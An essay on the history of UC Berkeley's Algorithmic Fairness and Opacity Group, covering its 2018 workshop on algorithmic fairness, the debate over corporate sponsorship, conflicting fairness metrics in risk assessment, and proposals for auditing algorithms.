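# AFOG's lectures and workshops on algorithmic fairness and opacity at UC Berkeley

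## The group, its sponsor and the plan for a first workshop, 2017–2018

The Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG) brings together faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who study how automated decisions treat people and why those decisions can be hard to understand. It belongs to the university's School of Information. Two professors there, Jenna Burrell and Deirdre Mulligan, directed it jointly in its first years and still led it in April 2021, according to *Grantee Spotlight* (2021), a profile by the American think tank New America.

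AFOG began as a "Working Group". During the academic year 2017–2018 its members met every two weeks, and questions from those meetings became the programme of a one-day workshop in June 2018, its best-documented event. Public lectures and a book panel followed in 2021 and 2022. By then "Working" was dropping out of the name. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), a paper on software used as evidence in court, omits the word in its acknowledgements, which thank AFOG's members for their help.

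### Opacity, fairness and two kinds of harm

The word "opacity" in the group's name goes back to a paper that Burrell published in 2016, which divided the opacity of algorithms into three kinds. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps its code and data to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from large sets of examples. The software weighs so many variables at once that its route to a result does not break down into reasons that anyone, including the engineer who built it, could follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, calls this third kind "cognitive mismatch".

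According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the three kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies. A court can order a company to hand over its code, which ends the secrecy but helps only people who can read code and does not reduce the mismatch. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful about the illiteracy and the mismatch, because engineers could build systems that explain their own results. Secrecy seems harder to address this way, because those who keep the secrets often have reasons to do so, and in some cases the public may not want them disclosed.

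Fairness is the more contested word. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares how different disciplines use it. Anti-discrimination lawyers tend to look for forbidden behaviour and for decisions based on protected traits. Social scientists look at power and institutions, while researchers in quantitative fields have long treated fair allocation as a mathematical problem. People from these fields can therefore agree that a system should be fair but mean incompatible things.

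Even within mathematics, fairness has more than one definition, and the definitions can conflict. Suppose a risk-assessment tool, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is used on two groups of 100 defendants. In group A 50 people will reoffend, and in group B 20 will. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend, so it treats the groups equally on both measures. But it flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who will not reoffend. It flags 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who will not reoffend. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, nobody can close that gap without making at least one of the other two measures unequal.

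A dispute of this kind broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some American courts use. Reporters at ProPublica compared how often it wrongly flagged black and white defendants, and the vendor replied with figures on how often its high scores proved right. Mulligan and colleagues attribute part of the bitterness to the two sides' failure to make clear how they were assessing fairness.

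*Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) sorted the technical research of the time by the harm it tried to prevent. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype about it, whether or not anyone loses a benefit. One example is image-labelling software that attaches an insulting label to a photograph. To prevent allocative harms, researchers had proposed rules such as "equality of opportunity", which asks that people who merit a good outcome get it at the same rate in every group. To prevent representational harms, they had tried to stop language software from amplifying gender stereotypes in its source texts, and had built more varied sets of test images.

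### A new conference in New York

Much of that research found a common venue in the same academic year, when New York University's law school hosted the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on 23 and 24 February 2018. The conference was then called FAT*, with the asterisk standing for "anything", because it grew out of narrower workshops with names such as FAT/ML, for machine learning. It adopted the name FAccT in 2020. In a press release a few weeks before the first meeting, FAccT promised 17 peer-reviewed papers, 6 tutorials and more than 450 attendees, including policymakers. The conference has since grown a great deal, and FAccT (2026) reported 985 full submissions for its ninth meeting.

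People connected with AFOG took part in FAccT from the start. The programme, FAccT's *Friday, February 23 Livestream*, lists Joshua Kroll of Berkeley as chair of the first session of papers. Mulligan and Michael Tschantz co-wrote one of the papers in that session, on discrimination in online personalisation. Kroll also taught a tutorial with two Berkeley colleagues on a shared vocabulary for the field, a subject close to that of the 2019 fairness paper. Kroll and Tschantz sat on AFOG panels four months later.

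One early critic, Sebastian Benthall, was also from Berkeley's School of Information, where he was a doctoral candidate. In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, he praised the conference for reaching beyond computer science but noted that few of its papers criticised large technology companies directly, while many dealt with software that city governments use. He thought the companies' power might explain this, and argued that well-meaning researchers were looking for technical patches to social and economic problems. Google and Facebook Research helped fund the conference. Benthall did not tie the gap to their money, and a single programme of 17 papers could not show whether the two were connected, but others later took up the question of sponsorship.

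### The workshop of 15 June 2018

AFOG's own workshop, "Algorithms are Opaque and Unfair: Now What?", directly addressed the complaint about technical patches. The organisers wanted as wide a range of answers to "Now What?" as possible, and their list included algorithms, interface design, law, standard-setting, labour organising and direct action. Burrell, Mulligan and Daniel Kluttz, a postdoctoral researcher, planned the day with two Google employees, Allison Woodruff and Jen Gennai. It took place in South Hall on the Berkeley campus.

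There were four panels, each on a topic that the fortnightly meetings had raised and not resolved.

| Panel | Panelists | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| The limits of technical fixes for unfairness | Moritz Hardt (Berkeley), Abigail Jacobs (Berkeley), Andy Schou (Google), Lena Z. Gunn (Electronic Frontier Foundation) | Sarah M. Brown (Brown University) |
| Whether imperfect automated decisions still improve on biased human ones | Angèle Christin (Stanford), Marion Fourcade (Berkeley), M. Mitchell (Google), Josh Kroll (Berkeley) | Deirdre Mulligan (Berkeley) |
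| Human autonomy and empowerment | Stuart Geiger (Berkeley), Jen Gennai (Google), Niloufar Salehi (Stanford) | Jenna Burrell (Berkeley) |
| How insiders and outsiders can audit algorithms | Michael Tschantz (International Computer Science Institute), Danie Theron (Google), Chuck Howell (MITRE) | Allison Woodruff (Google) |

Of the 14 panelists, five worked at Berkeley, four at Google and two at Stanford. The other three came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation; MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government; and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. The academics came from several fields. Fourcade is a sociologist, Christin works in a communication department, and Hardt is a computer scientist who co-invented the equality-of-opportunity rule.

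No panelist came from a government body; the closest was MITRE. Yet Burrell and colleagues said they hoped their readers would include policy-makers as well as researchers and practitioners. FAT* had slightly better government representation in February, when Kelly Trindel gave a tutorial on software that selects job applicants. The programme lists Trindel under both the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Pymetrics, a hiring-software company.

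The organisers published their account on 13 August 2018, with a separate write-up for each panel. They chose to write syntheses instead of minutes, and each one extends the discussion, takes a position and makes proposals. This suits a reader who wants something to act on, but it is less useful to a historian, because many arguments are attributed only to "the panelists" or "one panelist", and it is often impossible to tell what was said in the room from what the writers added later. For instance, four people from Berkeley wrote up the first panel, and only one of them, Kroll, spoke on any panel that day.

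### The argument over Google's money

AFOG was funded by a research gift from Google Trust & Safety, the part of the company that deals with abuse of its products. The same unit and the School of Information sponsored the workshop. Burrell and colleagues disclosed the gift in the front matter of their report but did not give the sum. They wrote that it was meant to support research across disciplines and conversation between industry and academia. Google also provided two of the workshop's organisers, a speaker on every panel and the moderator of the last panel.

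The case for such an arrangement is that it gives researchers access to people inside companies. Companies keep their systems secret, the first of Burrell's senses of opacity, and the people who know how a search engine or content filter behaves in practice mostly work for the firm that owns it. A workshop on auditing from within needs some of those people to take part. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, made related points when FAccT asked them to examine its funding. They wrote that a sponsor may follow research more closely if it funds it, and that research meant to change products benefits from contact with the people who make them. They also described sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems under study. They saw problems with foundation funding too, since many foundations' money comes from the same industry,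 and a conference that applies for it may take money from civil-society groups that have no other source.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), however, argued in a FAccT paper, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, that technology companies use the conference to certify their own commitment to ethics. They do not discuss AFOG, but the mechanism they describe could operate wherever a company pays for research on its own conduct. Their best evidence comes from medicine. Reviews of drug trials have found that company funding is associated with results favourable to the company, even where the methods are sound, because sponsors influence which findings get published and how authors interpret them. Two studies of medical society meetings found that every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor.

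Young and colleagues' main case from computing is an audit of Pymetrics that FAccT published in 2021. The company paid a team at Northeastern University to test its hiring software and set the scope of the test. The auditors found that the software met an American guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. For example, if half of the men pass, at least 40% of the women should. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including Trindel and the chief executive. The paper disclosed all these ties, and the company later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues thought disclosure was not enough, because the company had decided what counted as fair before the audit began. They also doubted that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is plausible but speculative.

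The evidence on results applies only weakly to a workshop like AFOG's, because a panel discussion doesn't end in a verdict that a sponsor can want, as a drug trial or product audit does. Young and colleagues also complained that industry's presence keeps discussion on data and models and away from politics. That complaint does not fit the Berkeley programme, which opened by questioning technical fixes and included labour organising among its remedies, which a sponsor is unlikely to favour. Their complaint about who gets to speak fits better. They wanted activists and people with direct experience of harm at the centre of such meetings, but in June 2018 Google had four panelists and civil-society organisations had one.

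FAccT's later history shows how hard it is to decide which sponsors to accept. In 2021 the conference suspended Google as a sponsor after two senior researchers left the company's ethical AI team in disputed circumstances. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* that the pause would last while they revisited the sponsorship policy. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* pointed out that the conference still took money that year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. In 2022 the conference's steering committee voted against accepting Google and Meta as sponsors, but DeepMind gave $75,000. Corporate sponsors supplied 71% of that year's $365,000 in sponsorship, by Barocas and Hildebrandt's account,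 and without sponsorship the conference would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of its essential costs.

Under its *Sponsorship Policy*, the FAccT conference keeps sponsors separate from its content. They pay into a general fund, have no say over papers or speakers, and cannot buy a place on the programme. AFOG's workshop could not have met that rule without becoming a different event, because staff from its sponsor, Google, helped organise it and sat on every panel. AFOG had good reason to invite Google's engineers, since they build the systems it studies, but Berkeley could in principle have invited them at its own expense. Google's gift allowed the group to keep running between events and perhaps gave busy employees a stronger reason to attend. It also made the group dependent, at least at first, on a company whose products fell within its subject. By 2021 the group had a second source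 of funding, a grant from a network of universities for public-interest technology.

At least one of the 2018 panelists, Niloufar Salehi, later raised the matter publicly. Salehi, who shared the third panel with Gennai, co-authored "Patron or Poison?", a 2019 conference panel on industry funding of human–computer interaction research. In December 2021 Salehi joined Young, Katell, Krafft and others in a letter to FAccT's executive committee about the conference's direction.

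## What three panels argued in June 2018: technical fixes, human judgment and appeals

The panelists who opened the workshop agreed that automated tools should aim for fair outcomes but rejected the idea that any single mathematical fix could deliver them. They also worried that focusing narrowly on what engineers can solve would draw attention away from the institutions that use the software. Better recognition of minority faces, for instance, might make it easier to put minorities under surveillance.

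### Where bias enters, and why the measures conflict

To show where bias can enter, Burrell and colleagues borrowed a scheme from *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016). It separates three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally judge people by, such as a prisoner's propensity to commit crime. Nobody can see these directly, so the decision-maker relies on an observed space of measurements, such as a family history of crime. The decision space contains the results, such as a prediction that the prisoner will reoffend after parole. Bias can arise when someone turns qualities into measurements, and again when an algorithm turns measurements into decisions.

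Burrell and colleagues use "construct space" a little differently, to mean the step that links raw data to the qualities of interest. Either way, the problem is construct validity, or how well a measure captures what it stands for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, that re-arrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. They put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates. The panelists thought that machine-learning engineers rarely ask about construct validity and concentrate on how well a model performs on the data they have.

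Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are alike in the construct space receive similar decisions. They showed that guaranteeing this requires assuming that the measurements are close to the truth, a view they call "what you see is what you get". Someone who believes instead that all groups have similar abilities will treat a gap between the groups' measurements as a distortion and want to correct it. Data cannot settle the disagreement, because the construct space cannot be observed.

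People who do trust the measurements still have to choose between definitions of fairness. The conflict behind the COMPAS dispute follows from an equation that Chouldechova (2017) set out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and the tool makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

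The invented tool described earlier, which wrongly flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in one group and 5% in the other, had a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2. If its FNR rises to 0.3, the false positive rate falls to 17.5% (1 × 0.25 × 0.7) in the group where half reoffend and to about 4.4% (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7) in the group where a fifth do. The first rate is still four times the second.

In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Chouldechova puts the gap that ProPublica found at nearly two to one. In the equation, the rest of the gap arises because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022)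 offers a method for trading off such measures, but the method works on observed data, so it cannot undo biased measurement unless the recorded outcomes are close to the truth.

### A fair score in an unfair bail system

One panelist argued that putting a fair algorithm into an unfair system will not fix it. The panelist gave the example of cash bail, under which an American defendant who cannot pay the sum a judge sets stays in jail until trial. The median bail is about two-thirds of a typical defendant's annual income, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). A more accurate risk score does not help anyone pay, so the panelist wanted policy changes instead.

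The panelist is right about the money, but better scores could still help some people. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulated bail decisions with a machine-learning model and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. In the simulation, though, the algorithm made the decisions. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, gave some judges scores from a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores. A separate analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues suggested that the tool's own recommendations on cash bail were harsher than necessary. So far the evidence favours the panelist, though partly for a different reason, which is that the scores have hardly changed what judges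 do.

As an alternative, panelists wanted organisations to state their goals and serve the best interests of their users as a whole. They discussed how, in late 2016, Google's first page of results for "Did the Holocaust happen?" included a link to a denial site, until Google apparently adjusted its algorithms. Few people would object to that change, but Burrell and colleagues conceded that such interventions are harder to defend on contested political questions. They proposed partnerships with civil-society groups to help decide when to intervene, which brings in more views but leaves open who decides when those groups disagree.

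More practically, they recommended that engineers document what their data measure and how well, and study reform movements in a field before building software for it. They also recommended that companies let outside researchers watch how their engineers work.

### Whether machines improve on biased judges

The second panel took its title from a common reply to critics, that automated decisions are imperfect but better than biased human ones. The panelists distrusted the comparison because people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. An image classifier may label a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A credit-scoring system that uses financial history instead of race avoids a loan officer's prejudices, but its scores still reflect earlier exclusion from credit. And many tools only provide advice, so their effect depends on how people use it.

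One of the panelists, Angèle Christin, had done fieldwork in four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Many judges and prosecutors there did not use the risk scores, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin calls this gap between the tools' intended and actual effects "decoupling", and lists foot-dragging, gaming and open critique among the ways staff limited the tools' influence. Some probation officers adjusted the criteria until they got the score they thought right for the defendant.

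Burrell and colleagues drew four objections from this research. Court staff felt that the scores did not capture professional judgment, and that nobody should decide in advance which facts may count. They also objected to using a system they could not inspect, and to deferring to a private company. No definition of fairness built into the software can answer these objections. The first two concern what a fair decision is, and the other two concern who may make it and on what terms.

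Later studies suggest that Christin's courts were not unusual. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing tool. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and found that they cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. In a national survey, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations, which seems to conflict with these findings. But judges can agree with a score without relying on it if they would have made the same decision anyway. That fits the field trial, where judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who never saw them.

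The panel's weakest step was to treat this resistance as a defence of fairness. A senior judge told Christin that the same case could end differently in two courts, or before the same judge two weeks apart, and added, "Is that justice? I think it is." Burrell and colleagues read this as a view of justice in which discretion serves people better than rigid rules, but a defendant who received a harsher decision because of the hearing date might disagree.

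Research on discretion only partly supports the judge. Stevenson and Doleac, also reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that when judges departed from a sentencing algorithm, black defendants tended to get longer sentences. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in prediction when federal supervision officers overrode risk ratings. Angelova and colleagues found that some of the 62 judges in their sample outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Other judges gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

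### Comparing decisions when accuracy is not enough

Burrell and colleagues warned against judging people and machines by accuracy alone because of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and so looks more accurate than it is. Engineers can usually catch overfitting by testing the model on fresh data, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's argument is stronger. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will is more than 95% accurate but useless to a judge. Accuracy also gives equal weight to jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one, and how to weigh those mistakes is a question of values.

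Researchers also face what they call the selective-labels problem, which is that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this because the courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the extra people whom lenient judges released showed how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to rely on assumptions.

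The workshop's answer was to use several comparisons. Burrell and colleagues proposed looking at error rates for each group and at how easily someone can interpret a decision. They also wanted researchers to examine cases where human and machine disagree, and to ask how each reached its result. This is a sensible method, and Angelova and colleagues learned a good deal from a similar one. But professionals cannot fully explain their intuitions, according to the write-up, so the account of how they decided may be incomplete. Also, when a judge jails a defendant whom the tool would have released, nobody learns which decision was right.

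Partly for this reason, the write-up's broader advice to study how to combine human and algorithmic judgment, rather than ask which is better, seems sounder. It recommended drawing on research into how flight crews and instruments share work, and testing whether users understand how a model behaves. The field trial is a reason for caution here too, since judges may do no better with a tool than without one.

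### Rekognition and its default setting

People also decide how to configure a tool, and Burrell and colleagues illustrated this with Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition service. Their main example was a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in which the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). They must have added this example after the workshop, because the ACLU released its test on 26 July 2018, almost six weeks later.

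The ACLU compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots and accepted any match that Amazon's software scored at 80% or higher, the default setting (Suppe, 2018, *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*). The software misidentified about 5% of legislators. When each face is compared with 25,000 mugshots, even a very low error rate per comparison will produce false matches. People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, according to the Innocence Project's *ACLU Report*.

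Amazon's advice on the setting was inconsistent. On page 131 of its 433-page manual, Amazon recommended 99% or above for many police uses. The manual also suggested that 80% might suit an app that groups family photographs. In a guest post on Amazon's own site, an analyst at the Washington County Sheriff's Office told police to use 85%. According to the ACLU, Amazon said on the day the test came out that it guided police customers to 95%. Burrell and colleagues argued that a low default, buried advice and conflicting instructions made users unlikely to choose a suitable setting.

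Their evidence about police practice was weak, because a blog post shows what one analyst recommended, not what officers did. A test at an 80% threshold also can't show how many false matches would remain at 99%. The ACLU of Northern California replied to Amazon that changing the threshold would not remove the danger, and that Amazon gave everyone the same default without asking how they planned to use the software. The write-up is well supported on the narrower point about the default, because customers who kept it got a setting that the manual described as suitable for family photographs.

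### Dignity and Article 22

Another objection, based on human dignity, is that reducing a person to a set of data is wrong however good the resulting decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data-protection regulators have interpreted it as a "general prohibition" with exceptions, such as explicit consent. American law had no parallel to this rule. Burrell and colleagues, following the scholar Meg Leta Jones, traced it to European experience of automated processing as a means of oppression, which led countries such as France and Germany to link data protection with dignity.

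The argument explains why better data would not satisfy a European critic, but not what to do if the machine's decisions turn out fairer. Wrongful imprisonment by a careless judge is also an affront to dignity. The word "solely" creates another difficulty, because an official who approves whatever the software proposes makes the decision in name only. The write-up did not resolve this, and ended with the question of whether justice might be a better goal than fairness.

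Article 22 was still in force in late 2026, but the EU was considering amendments to the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed them in November 2025, in a package that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They then had to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so any change to the article was still to come.

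### Flags, appeals and people who are not users

The third panel asked how people could challenge automated decisions about themselves. In a solo write-up of the panel, Burrell mentioned Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose health benefits fell sharply under a new allocation algorithm. The system had no built-in way to appeal its decisions.

Most large platforms offer one simple form of protest, a button for flagging offensive content. Flagging is quick, and companies can process the flags in bulk. But users have to pick a complaint from the company's list, often learn only whether the item broke the rules, and can't dispute the rules themselves. Burrell and colleagues, drawing on work by Crawford and Gillespie, concluded that flagging mainly gets users to help enforce the company's policies.

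Flags are even worse at revealing unfair allocation, because one person rarely sees the whole pattern. Employees who know only their own salary, for example, cannot detect a pay gap. Relying on complaints also gives the most work to the groups that designers understand least. The write-up suggested sharing that work with allies such as HeartMob, whose volunteers support women facing online harassment. It also suggested paying outsiders who report bias.

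Partway through, Burrell said that the word "user" had already appeared in the write-up about 40 times and that it was misleading. Court officials use a risk-assessment tool, but the defendant it scores may never touch it. If the tool had a button for reporting errors, the defendant would have to persuade an official to press it. Burrell preferred "stakeholder", which covers both officials and defendants.

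One model of accountability came from Wikipedia, where volunteers have automated more than 3,000 tasks with programs called bots. Anyone can write to a bot's owner through the bot's account, and if the owner does not respond, Wikipedia can take away the account and disable the bot. Each automated process therefore has a person who must answer for it. The comparison with companies and courts is weak, however, because stopping a bot costs no shareholder money, and responsibility for a court's risk score may be split between a vendor, a county and a judge. Anyone who wants a say in Wikipedia's rules must also spend a great deal of time on it, as Burrell acknowledged. Still, a court or welfare office could adopt the same basic rule by naming someone who must reply to complaints and suspending the system if nobody does.

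The central recommendation was to let people request human review, especially where they cannot opt out. Burrell's example was Indiana's automated welfare enrolment, which gave people no way to request one and kept them from benefits they were legally entitled to. Organisations should also disclose more, as American lenders do when they give reasons for refusing credit, and should not hide the human work behind an automated service. Burrell also wanted company teams to have measures of success other than daily active users.

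A more doubtful proposal was to consider dropping data about characteristics that people cannot control. Burrell admitted that this can reduce accuracy and that other data may substitute for what engineers remove. Removing data can also hurt the people the change is meant to protect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that tools that ignore gender may overstate women's risk of reoffending.

A human reviewer who sees the same file and score may repeat the mistake. Research on overrides, which bears on the second panel's subject, gives little reason to expect people to correct machines reliably. Review is most useful when the person appealing can add something new, such as proof that a record is wrong. It also depends on that person knowing that something went wrong. An applicant denied a loan by a biased system may have no reason to suspect bias, because it shows only across many applicants.

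## Auditing algorithms and the papers that followed, 2018–2022

Unfairness that is visible only across many applicants will go unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. The workshop's last panel discussed who might do that and how. Andrew Smart alone wrote up the discussion in the final part of the report by Burrell and colleagues, and added a good deal from his reading on how other industries use audits.

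Smart described an audit as a way to check whether a complicated process complies with company policy, industry standards or regulations. Ideally the auditor is independent and works from rules agreed in advance. The auditor should also examine the process as well as its results, because a badly controlled process can produce good results by luck. For example, a bank's software might treat men and women alike this year, even though nobody ever checked, and then stop doing so after the next update.

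In 2018, technology companies audited their accounts but did not commonly audit how they developed machine-learning software. One panelist described the clash of cultures as "slow down and do a good job" versus "permissionless innovation".

### What an auditor can see

Smart listed five ways to examine an online system, taken from a 2014 paper by the communications scholar Christian Sandvig and colleagues. In a code audit, researchers read the system's code. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what the system has shown them. In a scraping audit, they use software to send a site many queries and record the answers. In a sock puppet audit, they create fake users who differ in some trait, and in a crowdsourced audit, they recruit real people to test the system.

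Deirdre Mulligan pointed out that civil-rights lawyers would call the noninvasive user audit and the sock puppet audit "testing" rather than auditing. Officials use testing to look for evidence of discrimination. In a housing test, two people who are as alike as possible except for their race approach the same landlord. If the landlord offers a home only to the white applicant, the testers infer discrimination. The sock puppet audit follows this method closely. The noninvasive user audit, which surveys users, resembles it less because nobody poses as a customer. Testers need only a suspicion and a fair comparison, not the standard that an auditor needs, and in 2018 nobody had agreed on a standard for fair software.

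Smart cited a critic of testing, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that an experiment cannot isolate the effect of race the way a drug trial isolates the effect of a drug, because race is a social category rather than a separate factor. If that is right, an auditor who changes only the "race" field in a loan application could miss much of how race affects the decision.

Smart also distinguished black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a system's output, from white-box audits, in which the auditor knows how the program works inside, how the company developed it, or both. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) later separated those two kinds of knowledge. It used "white-box" for full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and "outside-the-box" for records of how the company built,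 tested and deployed it. A company can grant one without the other, and an auditor who has the weights but no records may find a bias without being able to trace it to the training data.

Casper and colleagues also showed why a system's output alone can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Developers who know the test can change the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw.

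Neither Smart nor Casper and colleagues thought companies had to publish everything. Smart mentioned a proposal by Joshua Kroll and others to use cryptography to check whether a program meets a stated criterion without anyone reading its code. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run whatever tests they like on a model they cannot copy. Both ideas make it harder for a company to use secrecy as an excuse for refusing an audit, though it could still object to the cost or the likely result.

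### The medical-device model and its limits

Smart's most detailed model came from medicine. American law requires medical device makers to keep a "design history file", which records what the designers set out to do, what they produced, how they reviewed and tested it, and every later change. The file also contains a hazard analysis, which the maker must update when new hazards appear. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the file during an audit.

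How strictly a maker must control a product's design depends on the product's intended use. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. A tongue depressor differs from a popsicle stick only in its intended use, and Smart thought the same could apply to an algorithm that can either recommend films or identify tumours.

The comparison has two weaknesses, both visible in Smart's account. The FDA can close a company that routinely fails its audits, but in 2018 it was unclear who would be held responsible if an auditor found something wrong with an ordinary algorithm. Unfairness is also harder to notice than a crash or a patient's death. Safety engineers start from the disaster they want to prevent and work backwards, but a biased system may run for years without a single event that prompts an investigation.

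Smart also doubted that audits work reliably even where they are well established. Most of the firms that suddenly failed in the 2008 financial crisis had received positive audit results just before. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, had warned that audits can become "rituals of verification", which calm people's fears without giving them objective facts. Start-ups and large companies were already selling audits for algorithmic bias, and Smart asked who would hold those auditors accountable.

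Smart made six recommendations. Companies should document each stage of development so that auditors can ask about fairness at every one. Researchers should study what would make algorithms auditable and develop hybrid audits that examine both the organisation and the software. The field should work out a standard of good practice like those in accounting and clinical trials. Auditors should avoid reports that only a few experts can interpret. Affected communities, non-profit groups, legislators and regulators should join the discussion. Smart called conferences such as FAT* a good start but "still not well-known outside highly specialized academic disciplines".

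None of the six calls for a regulator with the FDA's powers. Smart hoped instead that voluntary audits would make lawmakers less likely to overreact. That hope fits poorly with the evidence from medicine, since Smart also said that drug companies often audit themselves to prepare for outside inspectors.

### An audit from inside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al. 2020), presented at FAT* in January 2020, described an auditing procedure that a company's own staff could follow before launching a product. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. Two of the Google authors appear to have spoken at the AFOG workshop. Daniel Theron is almost certainly the "Danie Theron (Google)" on the 2018 panel, and Margaret Mitchell is probably the "M. Mitchell" of Google who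 spoke on the workshop's second panel.

Raji and colleagues called the procedure SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They explained it through an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's ethical principles apply. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely effects on society, but hardly examine the software. Raji and colleagues wanted independent experts and marginalised groups to contribute to the review, because developers may not recognise their own assumptions.

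In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who is building the product and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists how a product could fail and the consequences. The smile detector may not work for some autistic people or for customers from cultures where people smile less in photographs. A false alarm from the abuse software could break up a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

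The auditors then collect the product's documents, and may have to write missing ones themselves. These include a "datasheet", which describes the training data, and a "model card", which describes the model's purpose and how it performs for different groups. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that about 78% of the people in its training pictures are 45 or younger, so the auditors know to check how it performs for older customers.

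In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail in the ways they have listed, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and turn the smile trigger off by default. The consultancy might abandon the abuse software. All the records go into an "algorithmic design history file", an idea that Raji and colleagues say they borrowed from the medical device industry.

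The procedure includes much of what Smart had recommended in 2018, especially documenting every stage and studying the organisation and its software together. Whole passages also match the workshop write-up. The definition of an audit is nearly identical, and both texts use the tongue depressor and the popsicle stick. Smart evidently reused the write-up in the paper, although the preprint has no acknowledgements and does not cite the workshop. Smart may have held these views before the workshop, so the overlap does not show that the panel changed anyone's mind.

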